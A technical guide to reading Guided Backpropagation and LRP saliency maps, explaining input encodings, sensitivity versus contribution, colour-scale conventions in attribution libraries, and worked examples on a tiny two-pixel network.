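# How to Read Guided Backpropagation and LRP Saliency Maps: White Pixels, Black Pixels and Relevance Intensity

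## What a pixel attribution map records

A pixel attribution map, or saliency map, is an array of numbers that describes each pixel's part in a score that a neural network gave an image. Researchers make these maps to check a network's work, since a network can be very accurate on its test images and still depend on a coincidental pattern in the data. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) give this as one reason for wanting explanations in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) mapped an image classifier's score for "airplane", and the map seemed to attribute part of the score to the blue sky.

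Guided Backpropagation (2014) and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP (2015), both make the map by working back through the network from the score to the pixels. Guided Backpropagation tracks how fast the score changes and discards negative signals along the way, while LRP divides the score among the pixels. The numbers in the two maps therefore mean different things, though the maps can look much alike. Reading either one takes some knowledge of a network's inputs and outputs.

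### From pixels to a class score

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each pixel has a grey level from 0 to 255. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a network that Bach and colleagues trained on MNIST took in 784 numbers. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so even a small image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072. Programmers often rescale the values before giving them to the network. For some of their networks, Bach and colleagues rescaled the grey levels to between −1 and +1. The choice of numbers for dark and bright is called the input encoding, and it matters a good deal for reading a map.

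The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple function to the total, here the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and making a map does not change them.

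The final layer produces one number for each class, called the class score. A lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) gives a minimal example with a four-pixel image, a single layer and no ReLU. The score for "cat" is calculated as follows.

| Pixel | Value | Weight for "cat" | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 231 | −0.5 | −115.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
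| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The products sum to −97.9, and adding a bias of 1.1 gives a cat score of −96.8. With another set of weights, the same four pixels give a dog score of 437.9. A classifier normally picks the class with the highest score, so it would label this image "dog". For a single class, Bach and colleagues take a score above zero to mean that the class is present.

Many programs then convert the scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these values over all classes. Attribution maps generally explain the score before this conversion. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason when they generated images typical of a class. The probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" falls, so a map of that probability would partly show how pixels affect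 the "dog" score.

### Brightness, attribution and colour

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution map for one output of the network, such as the score for "4". An attribution method assigns a positive or negative number to every input value, and these numbers, arranged in the shape of the image, form the map. Each map belongs to one image and one class, so the same image has different maps for "4" and "9". A colour image has three numbers per pixel. To merge them, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude, whereas Montavon and colleagues suggest adding the three relevances.

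A pixel has a brightness in the photograph, a number that the attribution method assigns to it, and a colour that the display gives to that number. These are easy to confuse. When Bach and colleagues mapped handwritten digits, they found strong positive evidence for "4" in the blank upper part of an open-topped 4, where a 9 would have a stroke closing the loop. A pixel there is white paper in the photograph, and its attribution is a large positive number. On the screen it may be red, if the software follows the common convention of red for positive and blue for negative, or it may be white or black under another setting. A white pixel in the map need not be white in the photograph, and its colour doesn't mean that it ought to be white.

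The input encoding is another possible source of error. *Images are returned in wrong format (black and white exchanged)*, a bug report from the Swiss research institute Idiap, concerns this problem. The MNIST web page gave 0 as white background and 255 as black ink, the opposite of how image files usually store them. Under this encoding, raising a pixel's value darkens it.

### Sensitivity and contribution

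The table for the four-pixel image contains two maps. The column of weights is a sensitivity map, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the score. Raising the fourth pixel by one unit, for example, raises the cat score by 2.0. The last column is a contribution map, which shows how much of the current score comes from each pixel. The most important pixel differs between the two maps. The fourth pixel has by far the largest weight, but its value is only 2, so it adds 4.0 to the score. The second pixel has a modest weight but a value of 231, so it contributes −115.5, which is larger in magnitude than the entire negative score.

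Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. But an extra dollar is better put into the second, where it would add $10 to the final capital rather than $1.05.

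In a deep network no single weight connects a pixel to the score, so the gradient takes its place, measuring how fast the score changes when the pixel's value rises slightly. Simonyan and colleagues describe the gradient as the weights in a linear formula that approximates the network close to the given image. A pixel's contribution has no such obvious substitute in a deep network. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, accept weight times input as a sensible measure of contribution in a linear system. When the network contains ReLUs, researchers have to choose how to divide the score among the pixels, and LRP is one way to do it.

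On photographs, a sensitivity map can mark places that seem unrelated to the object. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares a sensitivity map with an LRP map for an image of a scooter. The sensitivity map has high values on stretches of empty street. A motorbike-like shape placed there would have raised the score, so these values aren't quite an error. The LRP map picks out only scooter-like structures. In another paper, Montavon and colleagues explain the difference with a picture of a car. Sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less a car, while LRP shows what makes it a car, which they call the more basic question. Both papers share authors with the original LRP paper, so this preference is not surprising, and someone who wants to know how to alter an image has good reason to prefer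 sensitivity.

Sensitivity and contribution can differ in sign as well as size. In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) take the score x1 − x2 for an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, so the score is 2. The gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives contributions of 1 × 1 = 1 and (−1) × (−1) = 1. So x2 has a negative sensitivity and a positive contribution. Both are correct, because raising x2 would lower the score, and its present low value supports the score. One would expect this of a pixel that has to stay dark.

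Hui and colleagues use this result to criticize contribution maps. If the contributions (1, 1) are treated as a direction in which to change the input, both values rise equally and the score does not change, so the map is useless to a scientist who wants to influence the outcome. Bach and colleagues instead criticize gradients, because the gradient at an image has no direct relationship to the score there. For example, adding 100 to a network's final bias raises every score by 100 but leaves the gradient unchanged. Both criticisms seem fair, and they are compatible. Each is about using a map to answer the wrong question, either using contributions to decide how to change the score or using the gradient to explain its current value.

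A contribution must also be measured from a starting point, called the reference value or baseline, which is the pixel value that a method treats as "nothing there". For weight times input, the baseline is zero, which is black in an ordinary image file and mid-grey when the values run from −1 to +1.

The split seen in the toy formulas also appears in a trained network. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network to forecast Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that serves as the standard example of chaos. Because they knew the equations, they could compute reference values for sensitivity and contribution without using the network. Each reference correlated best with the methods that share its definition. The correlation between the gradient group and the group that contains LRP was close to zero (−0.08 to 0.02) with the signs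 kept, and at most 0.35 with the signs dropped. Lorenz-63 has only three inputs, far fewer than a photograph, but photographs have no known answer to compare with.

A map's formula is a safer guide than its name to whether it shows sensitivity or contribution, because the field uses its terms inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses these labels for linear models, and Smilkov and colleagues use "sensitivity map" for everything. The sign of a gradient also depends on which quantity is differentiated. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), an early paper on gradients as explanations, gives a general definition under which a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the assigned class less likely, and a two-class definition under which it means that raising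 the feature makes the positive class more likely.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two pixels and one class, the digit "4", in bright strokes on a dark ground. Dark is −1 and bright is +1. The pixel x1 lies on a stroke of the 4 and should be bright, so it is a stroke pixel. The pixel x2 lies in the open top and should be dark, which makes it a gap pixel. Two neurons, h1 and h2, stand between the pixels and the score y:

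h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1)

y = 2·h1 − h2

The value of h1 grows with the contrast between stroke and gap. The value of h2 starts from a bias of 1 and grows with overall brightness. In the score y, h1 has a weight of 2 and h2 has a weight of −1, so contrast raises the score and brightness lowers it. The image counts as a "4" if y is above 0.

Take an image that has both pixels as they should be, x1 = +1 and x2 = −1. Running it through the network from pixels to score, the forward pass, gives:

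h1 = ReLU(1 − (−1)) = ReLU(2) = 2

h2 = ReLU(1 + (−1) + 1) = ReLU(1) = 1

y = 2·2 − 1 = 3

The score is above 0, so the image counts as a "4".

To get a pixel's gradient, we multiply the weights along each route from the pixel to the score and add the products. A ReLU lets the gradient through only if its total was positive in the forward pass. Both totals were positive here (2 and 1), so every route is open. For x1, the route through h1 gives 1 × 2 = 2 and the route through h2 gives 1 × (−1) = −1, so the gradient is 1. For x2, the same two routes give (−1) × 2 = −2 and 1 × (−1) = −1, so the gradient is −3.

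The plain gradient is therefore 1 for the stroke pixel and −3 for the gap pixel. Brightening the gap pixel from −1 to −0.9 lowers h1 to 1.9 and raises h2 to 1.1, so the score falls from 3 to 2.7, a drop three times the size of the step. Darkening the stroke pixel from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score only to 2.9.

These two numbers hold for images close to this one. As long as both ReLUs receive positive totals, the whole network reduces to y = x1 − 3·x2 − 1. If a larger change pushes either total below zero, that ReLU outputs zero and the paths through it stop contributing to the gradient, so the gradient changes.

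## Finding out what black and white stand for in the picture

In the two-pixel network, the gradient is 1 for the stroke pixel and −3 for the gap pixel. A program that drops the signs will show a white gap pixel and a dark grey stroke pixel, while one that keeps them will show a black gap pixel and a lighter stroke pixel. Both pictures are correct, so readers have to find out how the program turned the numbers into colours before they can tell what a white pixel stands for.

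Most programs convert a map's values to colours in five steps. They combine each pixel's colour channels into one number, keep or drop its sign, cap extreme values, rescale the values to a fixed range, and assign each one a colour. Smilkov and colleagues, who compared several kinds of map in their SmoothGrad paper, found the conversion "surprisingly nuanced" and warned that it can greatly affect the impression a map gives.

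### Combining the colour channels

A pixel in a colour photograph has three attributions, for red, green and blue, and a heatmap has room for only one. Julia-XAI's *VisionHeatmaps.jl*, the documentation of a plotting package, lists five ways of merging them. For a pixel with attributions of 3 for red, −2 for green and −1 for blue, they give:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 |
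| Largest absolute value | 3 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 3.7 |
| Sum of the absolute values | 6 |

Two common tools can treat the same pixel differently, so that it disappears in one picture and is among the strongest in the other. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, adds the channels and then takes the absolute value of the sum, which gives 0 here. The greyscale function in PAIR's *Saliency Library*, from a research group at Google, takes the absolute value of each channel before adding, which gives 6. A caption that mentions only "absolute values" could describe either method.

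The best rule depends on the question. The sum of a pixel's three gradients measures how fast the score changes when all three channels rise together. If the sum is zero, slightly brightening the pixel doesn't change the score, though changing its colour might change it a lot. For LRP the sum is the natural choice, because the three relevances are shares of one score. The sum of absolute values shows whether the network responds to the pixel at all, but not in which direction.

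### Keeping or dropping the signs

For gradients, Smilkov and colleagues choose between signed and absolute values based on the images. The digits in their version of MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient is a positive signal for the class and the sign is worth showing. On photographs from ImageNet, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest this is because the sign depends on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background.

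A magnitude display may look clearer, but it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. Losing the sign matters more for LRP, where the sign separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

Some programs square the values instead. Squaring also removes the signs, but it exaggerates differences. For example, attributions of −4 and −1 have absolute values in the ratio 4 to 1 and squares in the ratio 16 to 1. Alber (2019), in a chapter on software for explanation methods, compared the two treatments on SmoothGrad maps and found that the choice significantly affected the picture.

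A picture can also show only the positive values or only the negative ones. Captum has settings for this, and the Guided Backpropagation code in Olympus' *Saliency Map* returns the two separately. In a picture that shows only positive values, a pixel with no effect looks the same as one with a strong negative value.

### Capping extreme values

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest. If the highest gradient sets the top of the scale, the other pixels fall near the bottom, and the map "may end up almost entirely black". They found it sufficient to cap the values at the 99th percentile, so that the top 1% of pixels, about eight in a 28 by 28 image, all get the same colour.

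Suppose one pixel in a 784-pixel image has a magnitude of 100 and the other 783 are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a cap, those 783 pixels reach at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the eye can't tell from black. A cap at the 99th percentile lowers the top of the scale to about 2, so they fill the whole range. But white then means "at or above the cap", so the pixel at 100 looks no stronger than one at 2.

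Captum's rule sounds similar, but by default it caps the top values that together make up 2% of the total attribution, however many pixels that is. This limits a thin tail of high values but not a single dominant one. In this example, the extreme pixel alone holds about 11% of the total, so Captum's source code sets the top of the scale at that pixel's own value, 100, and the other pixels stay at 0.02 or below.

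A program can also hide the lowest values. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* describes a setting that excludes attributions below a chosen percentile from the highlighted areas. This reduces noise, but a pixel without a highlight may still have a small attribution.

### Rescaling four values

The next step fits the numbers into a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Suppose four pixels have attributions of −4, −1, 0 and 2, and that after this step a value of 0 is shown as black and 1 as white.

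| Attribution | Signs dropped | Stretched from minimum to maximum | Symmetric about zero | Only positives kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 (white) | 0 (black) | 0 (black) | 0 (black) |
| −1 | 0.25 (dark grey) | 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.375 (darkish grey) | 0 (black) |
| 0 | 0 (black) | 0.67 (light grey) | 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0 (black) |
| 2 | 0.5 (mid-grey) | 1 (white) | 0.75 (light grey) | 1 (white) |

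The absolute-value version drops the signs and divides by 4, the largest absolute value. The minimum-to-maximum version adds 4 to each value and divides by 6, the distance from −4 to 2. The symmetric version uses the range −4 to 4, so it adds 4 and divides by 8. The last version sets negative values to zero and divides by 2, the largest value.

The pixel at −4 is white in the first picture and black in the other three. Mid-grey stands for 2, −1 or 0, depending on the column. The minimum-to-maximum stretch is the hardest to read, because the grey that stands for zero changes with the map's lowest and highest values. If the attributions ran from −0.5 to 1 instead, zero would be at 0.33, a dark grey. Symmetric scaling keeps zero at mid-grey in every map, though one end of the scale may go unused, as in the symmetric column here, where no pixel is white.

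These methods take their limits from each map's own values, so white may stand for 2 in one image and 200 in another. This matters when comparing intensity across images.

Some pictures also use a nonlinear scale. iNNvestigate, a library for Keras networks, offers gamma correction, which raises each rescaled magnitude to a power (0.5 by default), so a value of 0.25 becomes 0.5. This makes faint areas easier to see and keeps the pixels in the same order of strength, but a pixel that looks half as strong as another may have only a quarter of its attribution.

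### Choosing the colours

A colour map then turns the rescaled numbers into colours, and here too white can stand for opposite things. *Visualizing Results*, part of the documentation for Zennit, another attribution library, distinguishes signed colour maps, which have a neutral colour in the middle, from unsigned ones, which grow steadily more intense. The lowest value is black in Zennit's plain grey scale but white in its white-to-red scale.

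The signed scales differ as well. With symmetric scaling, Zennit's blue-white-red scale shows zero as white, while its "coldnhot" scale shows zero as black. In "coldnhot", positive values go from black through red and yellow to white, and negative values go from black through blue to cyan. A white pixel therefore marks zero relevance in the blue-white-red scale but the strongest positive relevance in "coldnhot".

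The meaning of red also depends on the tool. Zennit's blue-white-red scale uses red for positive values, but Captum's default for signed maps uses red for negative and green for positive. Google Cloud uses green for positive and pink for negative when it displays integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image.

Even a neutral colour can mark a pixel that affects the output. For photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, Smilkov and colleagues made a sensitivity map for each class, rescaled both and subtracted one from the other. They drew the result from blue through grey to red. A grey pixel has equal rescaled sensitivity for the two classes, so it may matter a great deal to both.

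### What common tools do by default

Someone who knows which tool made a picture can often work out its settings, as long as the user left the defaults alone.

| Tool | Channels | Signs | Limits of the scale | A pixel at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | Merged by the user beforehand | Kept | Minimum and maximum | Colour varies with the map |
| Captum | Added | Dropped after adding | Zero and a cap on the top 2% of total attribution | White |
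| PAIR, greyscale function | Absolute values added | Dropped before adding | 0 to 1 after a percentile cap | Black |
| PAIR, diverging function | Added | Kept | −1 to 1 after a percentile cap | Middle of the chosen scale |
| iNNvestigate, heatmap function | Added | Kept | Largest absolute value in both directions | White |

Zennit's defaults need the most caution because they combine the blue-white-red scale with the minimum-to-maximum stretch, which doesn't put zero in the middle. Of the four example pixels, −4 would be blue, −1 white, 0 pale red and 2 red. Anyone who assumes white means zero would dismiss the pixel at −1 and see weak support in the pixel at 0. When the positive values are larger, zero falls on the blue side and looks like negative relevance. In Zennit's own example, values range from −0.5 to 1, and the shifted centre makes the map look mostly negative. The documentation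 recommends symmetric scaling for signed attributions, but the user has to switch it on.

Captum's default heatmap shows zero as white and the strongest values as dark blue. In a black-and-white printout, it would look roughly like a negative of PAIR's greyscale picture. Captum also leaves out the colour bar, the strip that shows which number each colour stands for, unless the user asks for one.

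The name of the tool doesn't always tell you what the colours mean. A plotting function from caiivs calls Captum's function but changes the defaults to keep the signs, lay the map over the photograph and add a colour bar. According to its guide, warm colours show support for the class. But red is negative in Captum's own signed scale, so the colour bar is worth checking.

Guided Backpropagation maps come in several styles. PAIR's example code draws one in greyscale, without showing whether values are positive or negative. Alber groups the method with techniques that try to recover the signal a network responded to. Programs often display the output of these techniques as a small colour image, rescaling each channel separately. But Guided Backpropagation doesn't reproduce the colours properly, so Alber draws it as a heatmap, which makes the signals easier to locate.

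### Pictures that include the photograph

Some displays combine the map with the image it explains. Captum can lay a half-transparent heatmap over a grey version of the photograph, so a dark spot may come from either. It can also multiply the photograph by the rescaled map. A pixel in the result is black if its attribution is negligible or the original pixel was black, and readers can't tell which from the picture alone.

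Some attribution methods multiply by the input as part of their formula. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gives simpler and sharper pictures, but questioned how much of the sharpness came from the network. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even when the sensitivity map has none.

Multiplying by the input also hides every pixel whose input value is 0. If black is 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognizes the ball correctly. Checking whether the method multiplies by the input, and which brightness is encoded as 0, helps avoid wrongly concluding that a blank area had no effect.

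### Do colour scales change what people conclude?

Experiments show that display settings can change how readers judge the same map. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people maps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks important regions at low resolution. A third saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines and a third saw masks that either showed or hid each pixel. In each trial, participants saw one map under nine settings and picked the versions that captured an outlined object well.

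The type of display made little difference when the map and the object overlapped little. As the overlap grew, approval rose nearly twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. The heatmap viewer seems to have discounted the fainter areas around the bear, which a mask shows as strongly as the rest.

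The most influential heatmap setting was the lower limit, below which every value gets the darkest colour. Participants preferred a higher limit for maps that spilled over the edges of the object, since raising it shrinks the visible area. Raising this limit can therefore make a map that covers too much of the background look well focused. The participants had little or unknown background in AI, and the maps were unsigned, so the study doesn't show how well anyone reads positive and negative signs.

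*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) varied the colours of saliency maps. Its 455 participants each looked at 16 images with their maps and judged whether a network's prediction was correct. The maps came from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME, a method that alters patches of the image and measures the change in the network's score. Each participant saw three colour scales. Average accuracy was 51.4%, barely better than guessing, yet average confidence was 73%.

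The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between the colour scales. This is weak evidence that colour doesn't matter, because the published tests compare participants with and without visual impairments under each scale, rather than one scale with another, and a better scale can do little to help people who are close to guessing. The 78 participants with visual impairments, most of them colour-blind, reported less confidence and more effort than those without under all three scales. The gap was wider with Cividis, a scale designed for people with colour vision deficiency, than with blue-white-red.

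In *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019) found that people tend to take darker colours to mean larger quantities. When the colours seem to vary in opacity, people also tend to take more opaque areas to mean larger quantities. The study found that these two tendencies agree on a light background and conflict on a dark one. Because of the first tendency, some people may read a magnitude display backwards when white marks the strongest pixels. The experiments covered data maps in general, and none of these three studies measured how often people mistake black for white in an attribution map.

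### What the caption must state

When a picture has no caption but its code is available, a quick check is to plot the array −4, −1, 0, 2 with the same function and see which colours come out. Otherwise the caption has to supply the information. Smilkov and colleagues do much of this in one sentence when they explain that lighter pixels have gradients of higher absolute value, which settles both the signs and the direction of the scale. A complete caption states:

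- the attribution method, the class whose score it explains, and any multiplication by the input
- the input values that stand for dark and bright
- how the channels were combined, and whether signs were dropped before or after
- any cap, lower cut-off or gamma correction
- the numbers at both ends of the colour scale, and the colour of zero
- whether the photograph is part of the picture

For the two-pixel network, a caption could read, "This map shows the gradient of the score for '4', not multiplied by the input. Dark input pixels have the value −1 and bright ones +1. The map has one channel and keeps the signs, with no cap or gamma correction. Black means −3, mid-grey means 0 and white means +3. The map does not include the photograph."

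## Reading a Guided Backpropagation map

In the two-pixel network, Guided Backpropagation gives the stroke pixel a value of 2 and the gap pixel −2, whereas the plain gradient gives 1 and −3. The values differ because Guided Backpropagation leaves out the paths through h2. It leaves out paths like these throughout a large network, so its maps need to be read differently from gradient maps.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to show what neurons in the higher layers of an image classifier respond to. The paper studied classifiers without pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping, for example, the largest value in each small window. An earlier tool, the deconvnet from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), relied on a record of where each window's largest value had been.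 A network without pooling has no such record, and the deconvnet's pictures for its higher layers showed no recognizable structure.

### The rule at each ReLU

All these methods send a signal backwards from the score, starting with a value of 1. The signal at a neuron is the sum of the signals at the neurons above it, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet calculation is essentially the same as the gradient calculation except at the ReLUs.

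Let z be the total that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, and s the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass. The signal that continues downwards is:

Gradient: s · 1[z > 0]

Deconvnet: s · 1[s > 0]

Guided Backpropagation: s · 1[z > 0] · 1[s > 0]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient therefore blocks signals at neurons that were inactive for this image, the deconvnet blocks negative signals, and Guided Backpropagation blocks both.

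| Forward total z | Signal s | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals because they belong to neurons that lower the output under study, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see only what raises it. They note that the result is not a true gradient "but rather an imputed version", so a value of 2 in the map doesn't mean the score rises by 2 for each unit of brightness. Their evidence for the method was that its images looked sharper than the deconvnet's. They did not test whether the map's values predict changes in the score.

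The rule applies to the summed signal, not to individual weights. Suppose an active neuron feeds two neurons above it, with weights of 3 and −1, and each of those neurons has a signal of 1. The sum is 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so it passes, but the negative weight has still reduced it from 3 to 2. In their lecture slides *Understanding How ConvNets See*, Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) simplify this by setting each negative connection to zero, which would give 3. Code written from the slides would therefore produce a somewhat different map.

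Some versions also apply the rule in only part of the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried it at every ReLU and, separately, only at the ReLUs in the convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. In the second version, negative signals can still pass through the layers between the convolutional layers and the score.

The backward pass can start at a neuron inside the network instead of a class score, as it does for many of the pictures in Springenberg and colleagues' paper. A white pixel then means that making it brighter would increase that neuron's activation, which may or may not raise the class score.

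### The two-pixel network

For the image with x1 = +1 and x2 = −1, the forward pass gave totals of 2 at h1 and 1 at h2, so both neurons were active. The score is y = 2·h1 − h2, and the backward pass runs as follows:

1. The signal at the score is 1.
2. The signal reaching h1 is 1 × 2 = 2. It is positive and h1 was active, so it passes.
3. The signal reaching h2 is 1 × (−1) = −1. It is negative, so the ReLU sets it to 0.
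4. The weights from x1 and x2 to h1 are 1 and −1, so x1 gets 2 × 1 = 2 and x2 gets 2 × (−1) = −2.

The missing route through h2 would have added −1 to each pixel. A magnitude display of the guided map would show the two pixels as equally white, although a small change to the gap pixel changes the score three times as much as the same change to the other pixel.

### Why some pixels are negative

Guided Backpropagation can produce −2 even though it discards negative signals, because no ReLU lies between the first layer's neurons and the pixels. The signals that leave the first layer are all zero or positive, but the last step of the backward pass multiplies them by that layer's weights, which have both signs, and adds up the results at each pixel. Captum's documentation states that the method backpropagates "only non-negative gradients", which is true at the ReLUs but not in this last step.

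Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet follows the same order. At each layer, it undoes the pooling, removes the negative values and then applies the filters in reverse, so filtering is the last step before the picture.

A first-layer neuron with weights of −1, 2 and −1 on three neighbouring pixels responds to a thin bright line on a darker background. If a signal of 3 passes back through its ReLU, the pixels receive −3, 6 and −3, which a signed display shows as a white line with a dark edge on each side. A neuron for dark lines, with weights of 1, −2 and 1, produces a black line with light edges.

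The neuron was active because the photograph had a bright line there. The weights tend to reappear where the image has the matching pattern, so the map can look like a drawing of the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method mostly recovers parts of the image. Their maps hardly changed when they chose another class.

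Some maps leave out the negative values. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Joshi and Guerzhoy, 2023) uses a variant of the method on a network that detects which way up a photograph is. According to the paper, a pixel stands out only if every step on some path from it to the output is positive, including the step from the pixel to the first layer. Most of the paper's map is black, which means zero or close to it. The gap pixel in the two-pixel network would also be black.

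### What white and black mean

In a signed display that runs from black through grey to white, white marks input pixels that would raise the score if brightened, and black marks those that would raise it if darkened. This reading covers only the paths through the network that Guided Backpropagation keeps, and it assumes that higher input values are brighter. The MNIST web page uses the reverse encoding, which swaps the two meanings.

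A black pixel can support the class, though it is easily mistaken for evidence against it. The gap pixel is black in the map because brightening it would lower the class score, so its current darkness supports the score.

The map alone doesn't show whether a pixel already has the right value, so the reader also has to look at the image. If the gap pixel is smudged, with x2 = −0.5 instead of −1, then h1 = 1.5, h2 = 1.5 and the score falls from 3 to 1.5. Both neurons are still active, so Guided Backpropagation still gives 2 and −2. The black spot is therefore the same in both maps, even though the pixel is already dark enough in the clean image and should be darker in the smudged one.

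### When the sign is wrong

In the example so far, the guided values have the wrong size but the right sign. The sign can also be wrong if h2 counts more heavily against the class. If the score is y = 2·h1 − 3·h2 and everything else stays the same, the clean image scores 2·2 − 3·1 = 1, so it still counts as a "4".

| Score | Pixel | True gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·h1 − h2 | x1 (stroke) | 1 | 2 |
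| 2·h1 − h2 | x2 (gap) | −3 | −2 |
| 2·h1 − 3·h2 | x1 (stroke) | −1 | 2 |
| 2·h1 − 3·h2 | x2 (gap) | −5 | −2 |

The stroke pixel is white in both guided maps, but in the second network brightening it would lower the score. Darkening it from 1 to 0.9 gives h1 = 1.9 and h2 = 0.9, and the score rises from 1 to 1.1.

More generally, if h2 has a weight of −w, the true gradient of the stroke pixel is 2 − w. Increasing the pixel's value has no effect on the score when w is 2, and lowers the score when w is larger. Guided Backpropagation gives 2 for every positive w because it discards the negative signal at h2, whatever its size.

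Checking the map against a plain gradient takes only one more backward pass. Where the two maps disagree in sign, the signals that Guided Backpropagation discarded outweigh the ones it kept, and "brighter would help" is false for small changes.

### Tinted edges on grey

A guided map shown as a small colour image is typically flat grey with thin coloured outlines. On a symmetric scale, grey means zero. Nie and colleagues explain that so much of the map is grey because the first-layer filters of a trained network mostly detect edges. Patches of the image without edges therefore probably activate few of these filters, and the ReLUs stop the signal there. Higher layers filter out more patches.

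The tints come from the colour channels. Each first-layer neuron has separate weights for red, green and blue, as Guerzhoy and Zhang point out when they display such weights as coloured patterns. Each pixel in the map therefore gets three values, which may differ in sign. Suppose they are 0.5 for red, 0 for green and −0.5 for blue, on a scale from −1 to 1. The display turns them into 75% red, 50% green and 25% blue, a muted orange. The orange means that more red and less blue would raise the score along the kept routes, whatever the pixel's colour in the photograph. If the three values are equal, the pixel is white, grey or black.

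Some networks have no edge detectors in their first layer. In Springenberg and colleagues' ImageNet network, edge detectors appeared only in the third layer, so the edges in a map can also come from several layers acting together.

Some patterns come from the layout of the network. Zeiler and Fergus saw regular artefacts in their deconvnet pictures of an earlier network's second layer, and traced them to a first layer that moved its filters four pixels at a time. The artefacts disappeared when they used smaller filters and moved them two pixels at a time. Guided Backpropagation also ends by passing signals back through the first layer's filters, so a regular grid in its map may have the same cause and be unrelated to the object.

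### What the method leaves out

Joshi and Guerzhoy defend leaving out negative signals. A pixel can raise the output by activating a feature that supports the class or by switching off one that counts against it. Far more features are absent from an image than present, so they prefer a map of what is present. Guerzhoy and Zhang add that the same pixel can be evidence for a cat's eye in one position and against one in another. In a plain gradient these effects partly cancel, and the resulting picture isn't very satisfying.

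This reasoning suits photographs of objects better than digits, since a 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly by a missing stroke. Suppose a network detects the closing stroke with a neuron h3 = ReLU(x2 + 2) and computes the score for "4" as y = 2 − h3. A dark gap pixel (x2 = −1) gives a score of 1, which counts as a "4", while a bright one (x2 = +1) gives −1, which doesn't. The gap pixel alone determines the classification, but Guided Backpropagation gives it a value of 0 because the signal at h3 is −1. The gap pixel was visible in the earlier network's map because its negative weight came in the last step, after the final ReLU. Whether a gap is black or grey in the map can thus depend on how the network detects it.

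Pixels that should be white can disappear in the same way. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) discuss a small network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays level. It can be written as y = 1 − h, with h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2). If both inputs are 0.25, raising either one raises the output by the same amount, so each has a gradient of 1. The two minus signs cancel in the plain gradient, but Guided Backpropagation sets the negative gradient to zero at h, before the second minus sign can cancel the first, and so gives both inputs 0. If both inputs are 1, h is inactive and both methods give 0, which Shrikumar and colleagues treat as a separate fault.

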